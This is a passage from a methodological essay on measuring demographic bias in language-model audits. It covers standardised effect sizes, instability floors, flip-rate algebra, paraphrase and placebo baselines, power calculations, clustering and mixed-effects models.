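Choi and colleagues warn that the two figures measure different things, because people described themselves while the model described a stranger. The denominators also differ. The human gap is divided by how much people differ from one another, and the model's gap by how much its answers vary when it repeats a task about the same blank candidate. If the standard deviation among Koreans were 0.6 points, for example, Claude's gap would be 0.68 standard deviations on the human scale, which is 1.7 times the human difference rather than five times.

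The standardiser also changes comparisons between languages. Multiplying the published effect sizes by the published standard deviations recovers Claude's raw gaps:

| Prompt language | d | Standard deviation across runs | Raw gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 2.04 | 0.201 | 0.41 |
| Japanese | 1.72 | 0.306 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 1.52 | 0.236 | 0.36 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.279 | 0.41 |

Korean has the highest d because Claude's answers were more uniform in that language. Its raw gap is the same as in English, and the largest raw gap is in Japanese. Another of the paper's findings holds in both units. Claude, GPT and Gemini attributed more Emotionality to women by an average of 0.33 points, compared with 0.08 for three models built mainly for East Asian languages. The first group's average is about 4 times the second's in raw points and 5.4 times in d.

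Averaging statements together also raises d. On the sixteen statements about Emotionality, Claude's d in Korean ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. Averaging them left the gap at 0.41 points but cancelled much of the noise, which raised d to 2.04. A questionnaire with more statements of the same kind would give a larger d for the same average difference.

For the four components of the trait, the paper also reports a second version of d that uses the pooled standard deviation. The raw gaps are the same, but the values are 42% to 54% lower. Fearfulness, for instance, falls from 1.44 to 0.81. When the groups are the same size, switching from the average of the two standard deviations to the pooled one can lower d by at most 29%, and by almost nothing when the two are similar. The two versions must therefore start from different standard deviations, and the paper does not explain why. The second version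 implies standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.70, close to those of single statements, so it may use individual ratings while the first uses averages of four.

A d of 2.04 describes how easily someone could guess the candidate's sex from one completed questionnaire. If the two distributions are bell-shaped and that far apart, a random "female" run scores higher than a random "male" run about 93% of the time. That is strong evidence of a consistent stereotype, but the gap is still 0.41 points.

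### Emergency calls

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to the case with no noise in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls and asked for one of five priority levels, from no police response (1) to an immediate specialised response (5). They used fifteen pairs of transcripts, in English and Mandarin, and the two versions in each pair differed in a sign of religion, gender or race. When the call described violence in progress, the models gave both versions nearly the same priority, with an average absolute gap of 0.015 levels. The average was 0.207 levels for more ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument.

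Each model classified each version thirty times at temperature zero. The only planned variation was in the caller's opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", which came from a pool of ten pairs. The researchers calculated d separately for each combination of model, scenario and language, so its denominator reflects little more than the variation these phrases caused. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

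| Model and language | Change to the transcript | Gap in levels | d | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5, English | Person followed home is a woman, not a man | +0.93 | 5.20 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Man near monument appears Muslim | −1.67 | −3.57 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Mandarin | Person followed home is a woman, not a man | +1.47 | 2.22 | 0.66 |

The smallest gap, ERNIE's, has the largest d. ERNIE's figures match a pattern in which all thirty answers to one version were the same and 28 of the thirty answers to the other were one level away. In that pattern, the standard deviation comes entirely from the two exceptions. With one exception, d would have been 7.5. With none, the result would have been as consistent as possible, but d would have been undefined because the standard deviation would have been zero. The largest gap in the audit was two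 full levels, for Claude in Mandarin, but Guey and colleagues report no d for it.

They rank the models by average gap in priority levels, which avoids the problem. The averages run from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek. A dispatcher can interpret them because each level calls for a different police response.

### Averages and templates

Auditors can also shrink the denominator by averaging over many inputs. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into thousands of sentences and collected 1.9 billion data points. For each sentence, they measured how many standard deviations a name's score was from the average of all names, then averaged the results over sentences, models and languages. Female politicians averaged 0.075 and male politicians −0.019, a gap of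 about a tenth of the usual spread between names on one sentence. The paper reports this gap as d = 0.989 because it divides the gap again by the spread between individual politicians' averages, which is much smaller.

The significance tests used averages for a good reason: the 784 million answers about 984 politicians are not independent observations, and treating them as independent would have made almost every p-value tiny. But the unit that suits a significance test may not suit an effect size. Here 0.989 means that the two groups' averages overlap only partly, while 0.094 describes the typical shift in a single sentence.

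Uniform test materials can enlarge a standardised effect, as averaging can. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, here to detect which group a text mentions. They measured the separation between two groups of texts by the Mahalanobis distance, a version of d for many dimensions, given by s² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ, where Δ is the difference between the group centres and Σ describes the spread within groups. For GPT-2 Small, the separation for gender was 10.4 with sentences built from templates and 5.3 after a language model had paraphrased them into more natural prose. Across three models and four kinds of group, the separation typically fell by half, and for Qwen2.5-7B it fell by 62% to 76%.

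The probes still separated the groups almost perfectly, so the paraphrases obscured little of the information. Hai and Li attribute the higher figures to the regularity of the templates, although a ratio alone can't show how much the centres moved and how much the spread grew. The models were small or old, so the factor of two may not hold for current ones. The activations also encode the words "woman" and "man" for reasons unrelated to bias, and even a large separation does not show that the model treats anyone worse.

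### Cohen's labels

Many audits describe a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Elbouanani and colleagues call these cut-offs "standard heuristics", and the difference between female and male politicians is large by these standards.

Jacob Cohen proposed the labels "small", "medium" and "large" to help behavioural scientists plan sample sizes when they had no better estimate of the effect to expect. He wanted a careful observer to be able to notice a medium effect with the naked eye. He illustrated the labels with differences between people, such as the difference in height between girls of different ages, which was small between 15 and 16, medium between 14 and 18, and large between 13 and 18.

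These examples make sense because the denominator is the variation among girls of the same age, which anyone can see. Most people have no similar experience of the variation among thirty runs of one prompt. In the invented example above, the gap of 0.05 points is below "small" when the auditor divides by the spread between applicants, "medium" when the auditor uses the spread between repeated runs, and well above "large" with the spread between names. The labels therefore depend on the auditor's design at least as much as on the model's behaviour.

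### Better yardsticks

An audit of ratings should report the standard deviation between applicants alongside the raw gap. Readers who need a standardised effect, perhaps to combine studies that used different scales, can then calculate one. Even this standard deviation depends on the test materials. If every résumé in the audit were strong and the standard deviation were only 0.4 points, a gap of 0.05 would have a d of 0.13 instead of 0.04. The test applicants should therefore resemble those the system would assess in practice.

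Human judgements make a good baseline when people and models rate the same material on the same scale. An auditor could ask recruiters to score the same résumés as the model, then compare the two gaps in points. Two values of d are comparable only if both divide the gap by the same kind of spread, and the values for Claude and the Korean respondents did not.

In hiring, the most informative comparison for a name gap is often the effect of a qualification. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, expressed the value of a White name in years of experience. An auditor can make this comparison by changing the qualification on some of the résumés. Suppose two more years of experience raise a model's rating by 0.25 points on average. A name gap of 0.05 points is one fifth of that, or about five months of experience if the effect is proportional. The standardiser cancels out of this ratio, so the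 answer is the same for every denominator in the table. However, the auditor must measure the effect of the qualification precisely, because dividing by an uncertain number near zero can produce almost any result. If experience barely affects the ratings, even a tiny name gap will look equivalent to many years of it, so the audit should report both effects in points alongside their ratio.

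## Is the difference larger than the model's own instability?

When Gao and colleagues swapped White and Black names, Llama-3.1-8B changed its decision in 15.2% of pairs. The name didn't necessarily cause all of those changes, because the two members of a pair are separate requests, and a model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. It can also react to a change of wording that has nothing to do with race. Both effects contribute to a flip rate, and an auditor who hasn't measured them can't tell how much of it is due to the name.

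### Sending the same input twice

The instability floor is how often a model changes its decision when someone runs the same input again. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for clinical agents, which are language models that work through a patient's case in several steps. For each invented case, the agent assessed urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided whether to admit the patient, chose pain relief and wrote up the visit. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the agent prescribed an opioid. They ran each of the sixteen cases ten times, unchanged.

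Ten runs make 45 pairs, so sixteen cases with six outcomes each gave 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which the calling software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 374 of them. The noise floor is therefore 8.7%, with a 95% interval from 5.6% to 11.7%. The interval is wide because there were only sixteen independent cases.

The floor was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The model had no criteria for the second decision, and that vagueness may explain some of the instability. Of the 96 combinations of case and outcome, 75 had the same result in all ten runs, so the floor came from the other 21. An audit built around borderline cases will therefore have a much higher floor than one built around easy cases.

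Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size, with about four billion parameters each, were at opposite ends of that range, so size was a poor predictor of the floor. Four of the six were small models with compressed weights running on a laptop's graphics processor, so their floors are weak evidence about large current models. An auditor has to measure the floor on the system being audited.

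### Reducing the floor

Much of the floor comes from sampling. A model normally draws each next word at random according to the probabilities it calculates, but at temperature zero it always takes the most probable word. When Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature to zero on the four local models, the floor fell to zero for three and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. For a model they tested on a commercial server, it fell from 10.0% to 2.4%.

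The model's instability can remain because the probabilities themselves vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the hardware and on which other users' requests the provider processes at the same time.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, the records and the pass mark fixed and measured how much the arithmetic affected decisions. Rounding can change a decision only if the score is within the rounding error of the pass mark. For a model with four billion parameters, a common lower-precision setting changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both. Effects this small can't explain flip rates of several per cent.

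Larger changes to how a provider runs a model can matter more. When Zhang and Chu served a 24-billion-parameter model with compressed weights, it selected 54% of people instead of 45% in an employment task. The gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the audit's tolerance of 5, so the compressed model passed. At the original selection rate, however, it failed too. An audit should therefore record how the provider served the model as well as the model's name.

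Running each input several times and taking the majority decision can also lower the floor. With five runs per decision, the main clinical model's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%. Voting works well when a model gives one answer far more often than the other. If it answers yes 90% of the time, two single runs differ 18% of the time, but two majority votes of five differ less than 2% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model answers yes half the time, because majority votes then differ as often as single runs do.

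Both methods change the system under test. If an employer uses a model at its default temperature, an audit at temperature zero can miss a large shift in probability that leaves the most probable answer the same, or exaggerate a tiny shift that changes the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend auditing at the deployed system's settings and reporting the floor separately for each decision.

### How bias enters the flip rate

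Suppose a model says yes to a profile with probability p₀ under one name and p₁ under another, and that all runs are independent. Two runs under the first name differ when one gives yes and the other no, in either order, which has probability 2p₀(1 − p₀). This is the floor for the first name. The floor for the second is 2p₁(1 − p₁), and the mean of the two is

p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁².

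A counterfactual pair has one run under each name. The two decisions differ with probability

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is (p₁ − p₀)². Therefore

expected flip rate = mean floor + (p₁ − p₀)².

If the name has no effect, the flip rate equals the floor set by the model's own instability; otherwise it exceeds that floor by only the square of the effect.

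| Chance of a yes under each name | Mean floor | Expected flip rate | Added by the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

A ten-point bias, more than three times the largest racial gap Gao and colleagues found, adds one percentage point to the flip rate. A two-point bias adds 0.04 percentage points, too little for an audit of ordinary size to detect. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

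Auditors often measure the floor, the flip rate between repeated runs of the same prompt, for only one of the two names, which can be misleading. If the model gives a particular answer with probability 0.60 for the first name and 0.70 for the second, the flip rate between names is 0.46, but the floor for the first name alone is 0.48. The model would appear more stable when the name changed than when nothing did, despite a ten-point bias.

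The bias can be measured from the direction of the flips, which the flip rate ignores. If the probability of a yes is 0.30 for the first name and 0.40 for the second, a thousand pairs would on average include 280 in which only the second name got a yes and 180 in which only the first did. The difference of 100 pairs is the full ten-point bias. McNemar's test uses only these two counts, so it needs no estimate of the floor, however unstable the model is.

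Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed this by simulating audits of 300 cases with one run per condition. When the probability of a yes rose by up to ten points in every case, the flip rate was 12.2% against a mean floor of 11.5%, yet the signed test detected the bias in 94% of simulations. When the probability rose in half the cases and fell in the other half, the flip rate was 11.7%, but the test reached significance in only 5% of simulations. A model with this second pattern treats individuals differently because of their group without favouring either group on average. An auditor has to run each case several times under each condition to detect it.

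### Comparing runs with the same seed

The floor and the flip rate must also come from runs made the same way. Some providers let users set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Two requests with the same seed share some of their random variation, so their answers tend to agree more often.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to treat invented patients who differed only in race and sex. When they sent Gemma 3 12B an identical prompt with two different seeds, its decision about strong opioids changed in 17.9% of pairs. When they changed the patient's identity but kept the seed, it changed in 5.7%. These rates can't be compared directly, because only the first includes the variation caused by changing the seed. When they changed both the identity and the seed, 19.3% of decisions changed, slightly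 more than the 17.9% from changing the seed alone.

In the study's larger panel of 24 model configurations, the flip rate for a change of identity exceeded the floor by a median of half a percentage point. For a yes-or-no decision, a difference of about seven percentage points in the probability of a yes in every case would produce an excess that small. The small excess therefore can't rule out bias, and the study's tests of signed differences are better evidence of whether the models are biased.

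Using the same seed for both patients can make a signed comparison more precise, because some of the noise cancels. The benefit depends on the model and the provider, and Young and Matthews found none in half of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed.

### Rewording the input

The instability floor measures how much a model's outputs vary when it receives exactly the same text twice. A name or gender swap changes the text, and models can be sensitive to almost any change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore propose comparing the effect of a swap with a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much outputs change when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning.

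One study used 919 medical exam questions about diagnoses for which the patient's gender was irrelevant. One version of each question had every gendered word swapped, and another had one sentence paraphrased by a language model. A model with eight billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, and chance could easily explain the difference. Without the paraphrases, 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of sensitivity to gender. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The larger model did respond to gender more than to rewording alone, but by much less than the 7.4% suggests.

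The amount of rewording affects how often a model's answer flips. On one medical question, a model's flip rate rose from 6% when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to 14% when it changed 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with an extensive paraphrase would make the swap look harmless, so Yang and colleagues aimed for paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the swap, to within half a percentage point.

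Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with questions such as whether the patient can manage at home. Its creators had reported that changing gender and writing style affected language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on three questions and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding expressive language such as "really". With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only five showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrases did. All five involved expressive language and the smaller model, so neither gender edit produced a significant result.

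When they used repeated runs of the original text as the reference, the effect of the edit exceeded it in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two for the gender swap. In 12 of those 14, the effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of reference may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, an edit can change the output more than a rerun does without changing it more than an ordinary rewording would.

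To check that the method could detect an effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no greater effect than paraphrasing, and the fifth showed a barely significant one. These controls show that the method detects a very large effect and rarely produces a false positive, but not that it would detect a bias of two percentage points.

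### Measuring change in the probabilities

Flip rates miss any change that leaves the answer the same. Two of the five measures, the divergences, avoid this by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each answer. If P(k) is the probability of answer k before an edit and Q(k) its probability afterwards, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k)/Q(k)],

with the sum taken over all possible answers. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets of probabilities with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

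JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) lies between 0 and 1. If an edit lowers the probability of a yes from 95% to 85%, the model's most probable answer is still yes, but the JSD is 0.021. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, divergences detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. The advantage was greatest when a model gave almost everyone the same answer. However, calculating divergences requires the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

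Neither measure has a sign. The JSD is 0.021 whether the probability falls from 95% to 85% or rises from 85% to 95%, so on its own it can't show whom a model favours.

### A real preference that changes almost no decisions

Yang and colleagues measured the direction of the effect in a separate experiment with 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3-32B to name each person's profession, then swapped the gendered words and asked again. They estimated the average effect on the log-odds of "professor" with a regression that coded swaps towards female as +1 and swaps towards male as −1. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5.

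A drop of 0.5 in the log-odds would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38% for a biography on which the model was evenly divided, but hardly any biographies were that close. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so the shift rarely reversed an answer, and the gender swap produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than the paraphrase. The regression left no reasonable doubt about the direction of the preference, but it had almost no effect on the answers for these biographies. It would matter more for a set of people whose professions were harder to identify.

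### Is the paraphrase baseline too strict?

A paraphrase may change a text's meaning. In one example, the patient's "somewhat intense ache" became a "fairly intense ache". This paraphrase changed a single token, as the matching gender swap did, but a careful doctor might respond to the difference. If paraphrases carry real medical information, they should change some answers. Those changes inflate the baseline that a gender swap, which shouldn't change any answers, has to exceed. Yang and colleagues accept this point and say a null result means only that the effect of the tested edit was indistinguishable from that of rewording. Their medical samples were also small.

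A more basic problem is that most of their comparisons ignore direction. Suppose a name raises the log-odds of a yes by 0.5 for every applicant, while a paraphrase raises them by 0.5 for half the applicants and lowers them by 0.5 for the rest. An unsigned comparison would show no difference between the two, because the typical change is the same size. But the name helps every applicant who has it, and the paraphrase has no average effect. A name can therefore produce a real directional bias even when it changes outputs no more than a paraphrase does.

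Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models on 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023 after auditing Claude 2.0 with it. Each scenario asks for a yes-or-no decision about a person. Yang and colleagues compared a 60-year-old White man with 14 other profiles, each of which changed his age, race or gender. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.00 in Llama 3.1 70B. But after correction for multiple tests, none of the 14 contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline in either model.

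That result shows that the amount of change was not unusual, but the average of 1.00 may still not be an accident, because none of the five measures tested its direction. All four racial contrasts and both gender contrasts had positive averages in both models. These contrasts are far from independent because they share one reference profile, but dismissing them would require a signed test across the 70 scenarios. The re-analysis also used different models, and Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't contradict the original findings about Claude 2.0.

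Signed tests need protection against wording effects too. When the same researchers repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, they found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups. But paraphrasing also significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons after the same correction. Rewording can evidently shift answers in one direction, perhaps because one language model wrote all the paraphrases in a similar style. If an auditor rewords one group's text and not the other's, that shift will look like bias. Using the same wordings for both groups avoids this, because a wording that raises both groups' probabilities equally does not change the difference between them.

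### Placebo attributes

Describing a person's race or gender adds personal information to the prompt, which rerunning or paraphrasing it does not. A third comparison therefore uses a placebo attribute, a detail about the person that should not affect the decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues used eye colour, and added an invented nationality to test the effect of an unfamiliar word. They would treat a demographic difference as credible only if it exceeded the changes from eye colour, the invented nationality and an identical rerun.

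They tried this on four cases with six decisions each. Changing the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, altered 6 of the 24 decisions. The identical rerun altered 5, so the model's own instability could account for the 6. Changing the eye colour altered 2 decisions, and the invented nationality altered 1. The trial was too small to establish anything more, and an accidental rewording of one of the reference prompts affected all of these comparisons.

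Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, made a closer match by inserting the word "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in questions from a fairness benchmark. They recorded the change in F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Averaged over five models, it rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". So adding a word doesn't by itself explain the average effect of "Black". But in Qwen3-235B, "standing" changed the score more than either racial word, and in Qwen3-8B none of the three changed it by more than 0.003. A higher score means that the model answered more questions correctly, not that it favoured the group. One placebo word may have peculiarities of its own, so an audit should use several, just as it should use several names for each group.

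A placebo is also less useful if models react to it as they would to a demographic signal. Vohra and Ravikiran's models declared ties between candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such comparisons were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, about as often as when the candidates differed in race or gender. The models could therefore have treated both conditions alike because they recognised the test, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat the same names in ordinary use. A neighbourhood is also a doubtful placebo because it can indicate race.

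Placebos can also expose faults in an auditor's questions. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the demographic comparison and made the models choose whether it was a fairness test. The models classified it as one in 70% of cases, but they did the same for 74% of placebo comparisons, which contained no demographic difference. When the models could describe the purpose in their own words, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. The high figures came from the forced choice. Without the placebo, the 70% would have looked like proof that the disguise had failed.

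## How many observations does a small effect need?

An audit needs more observations to detect a smaller effect, and a gap one fifth the size needs 25 times as many. This calculation assumes that the observations are independent. An audit that reuses a few résumés, names or prompts can make a hundred thousand model calls and still yield only a few hundred independent observations.

### The sample-size formula

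The *power* of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the standard planning formula to tests that compare two language models on the same questions. It works equally well for one model that reads the same résumés under two names:

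n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

Here n is the number of pairs, δ is the gap to detect and V is the variance of the differences within pairs. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

In a yes-or-no audit, the difference within a pair is 1, −1 or 0. Its square is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match, so the average square is the flip rate f, and the variance is V = f − δ². GPT-3.5-turbo had a flip rate of about 6% in the audit by Gao and colleagues. At that rate, detecting a one-percentage-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.0599 / 0.0001, or about 4,700 pairs.

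If the auditor instead gave White names to one set of résumés and Black names to a different set, and the model approved about half of them, the audit would need about 39,000 résumés per group. V would be p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), or about 0.5, because it would include the differences between strong and weak résumés, which cancel within pairs.

| Gap to detect | Pairs, 3% discordant | Pairs, 6% discordant | Pairs, 15% discordant | Résumés per group, unpaired |
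|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 580 | 1,170 | 2,940 | 9,810 |
| 1 point | 2,350 | 4,700 | 11,800 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 points | 9,410 | 18,800 | 47,100 | 157,000 |
| 0.2 points | 58,900 | 118,000 | 294,000 | 981,000 |

The table also shows that the auditor needs more pairs to detect the same gap when a model often changes its decision for no reason, because such a model produces more discordant pairs. Pairing reduces the required sample size less when the model gives most candidates the same answer. At an approval rate of 10%, the unpaired design needs about 14,000 résumés per group to detect a one-point gap.

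Rearranging the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.8 standard errors. In their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran report minimum detectable effects of 0.47 percentage points for hiring decisions and 0.064 points for hiring ratings. The rating gap they measured between Black and White names, 0.047 points, is below the threshold for ratings. If that were the true gap, an audit of the same size would reach significance only slightly more than half the time.

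### Clusters and the design effect

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studies hiring in Japan using 43,200 model calls, one for each combination of 60 résumés, 24 names, two jobs per résumé, five models and three conditions. Repeating these calls with the same résumés and names would reveal little about how the models treat other candidates. *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* (Lahey and Beasley, 2016) discusses a similar difficulty in field experiments, called the "limited template problem".

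Observations that share a résumé, a name or a template form a *cluster*, and their results tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike they are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, so it is 0 if the clusters do not differ and 1 if all the observations within each cluster are identical. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it determines the *design effect*, a measure that Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

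design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of observations per cluster. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

Even a tiny correlation within clusters can matter when the clusters are large. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. Twelve models judged 63 items, such as pieces of code and forum comments, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts. Combining the ten repeats of each condition reduced 84,088 calls to 8,387 observations, about 133 per item. The ICC for items was only 0.066, but the design effect was 1 + 132 × 0.066, or about 9.7, so the 8,387 observations carried roughly as much information as 870 independent ones. Adding more models would hardly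 have helped, because as the number of observations per item grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of items divided by the ICC, which is 63/0.066, or about 955.

Temkit's overall effect, a shift of about five percentage points towards "no" (d = −0.17), was large enough to remain clear, but the result for forum comments, of which there were only 21, was not. For the comments, a test that treated every observation as independent gave a p-value below one in ten million, but when Temkit resampled whole items, the 95% interval for d ran from −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero.

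The design effect is a rule of thumb. For Temkit's overall result, it implies an interval 3.1 times as wide as one for independent observations, but resampling items gave an interval about 1.9 times as wide. Temkit puts the minimum detectable d at about 0.10 after a correction for 22 tests, but the formula gives 0.13 with that correction and 0.095 without it. Both of the formula's values are below the observed 0.17.

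### Clustered standard errors

An auditor can also account for clusters without estimating the ICC. Miller brought clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. For an audit, the calculation starts with the difference d within each pair and its deviation from the average difference. The auditor adds up the deviations in each cluster c, squares each total, sums the squares and divides by n²:

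SE² = (1/n²) × Σ_c [Σ_i (d_ic − d̄)]²

Deviations that point in the same direction within a cluster add up, which makes the clustered standard error large. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

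Ratings in a paired audit are always correlated, but the number of observations needed depends on whether the differences between paired ratings are correlated. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, 120 prompts received 20 answers each, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.258. For comparisons between sets of prompts, the 2,400 answers therefore provided about as much information as 407 independent answers. But every model answered every prompt, so the same correlation made comparisons between models more precise.

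The audit by Gao and colleagues lost almost no precision by building four pairs from each advertisement instead of using independent pairs. Their interval for GPT-3.5-turbo, which comes from resampling whole advertisements, extends 0.30 points to each side of the estimate, the same width the formula gives for 24,024 independent pairs. However, resampling advertisements does not show whether a few unusual names influenced the result, because the names recur across advertisements.

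Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few clusters. *Position* (2025) warns against using the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, and proposes a Bayesian model for small clustered samples. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a more general Bayesian framework that uses *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for a group with little data towards the average of the others. For larger samples, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole clusters.

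### These prompts, or all prompts like them

Which clusters matter depends on what the auditor wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all questions similar to those in the set. Similarly, an auditor can estimate the gap for the résumés and names tested, or for all résumés and names like them.

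If a claim covers only the materials tested, the only uncertainty comes from the model's instability, and the auditor can make that as small as they like with enough repeats. A claim about similar materials in general adds uncertainty about the choice of materials, which repeats cannot reduce. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*. The ordinary standard error suits the wider claim but is too large for the narrower one because it includes variation between questions.

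An employer checking one screening prompt needs to generalise to future applicants, but doesn't need to sample other wordings. A researcher who claims that a model favours women in hiring needs to sample a variety of jobs, names and wordings as well as résumés.

Collecting more data can make an interval more misleading if all the data come from a single wording. Messing (2026) demonstrated this with simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. As the number of items grows, the interval narrows around the result for that wording, which may differ from the average over all suitable wordings. A supposed 95% interval then contains that average less and less often.

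### A model with several sources of variation

Résumés, names and models can all vary at once, and one set of clusters can't represent them all. A *mixed-effects model* estimates several sources of variation together. Its *fixed effects* are quantities of direct interest, such as the average gap. Its *random effects* are deviations that it treats as draws from a wider population. A version for ratings is:

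rating = α + βG + item + name + model + G × (item gap + model gap) + noise

G is 1 for one group's names and 0 for the other's, so β is the average gap between the groups. Every other term except α is random.

| Random term | What it represents | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some résumés are stronger | Counting differences in quality as noise |
| Name | Names within a group receive different ratings | Mistaking a few unusual names for a group effect |
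| Model | Some models rate everyone more harshly | Counting differences in strictness as noise |
| Item gap | The name matters more on some résumés | Generalising from a few sensitive résumés |
| Model gap | Some models have a larger bias | Generalising from one strongly biased model |

An auditor who varies the wording can add a wording gap in the same way. For yes-or-no decisions, the same sum predicts the log-odds of a yes. Treating models as random effects makes sense only if the panel can represent a wider population of models. Messing treats them as fixed effects because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

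Leaving out the gap terms, which let the bias vary between names or models, can make a result look more general than it is. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that women's names raised ratings by 0.162 points on a scale from 1 to 10, with an interval from 0.121 to 0.203. Their mixed-effects model had random terms for résumé, name pair and model, but each term shifted the male and female ratings equally and so cancelled out of the comparison. The interval therefore does not account for variation in the bias between names or models. The bias did vary between models, with d_z ranging from 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.38 for GPT-4o. With twelve name pairs and five models, an interval for names and models in general could be considerably wider.

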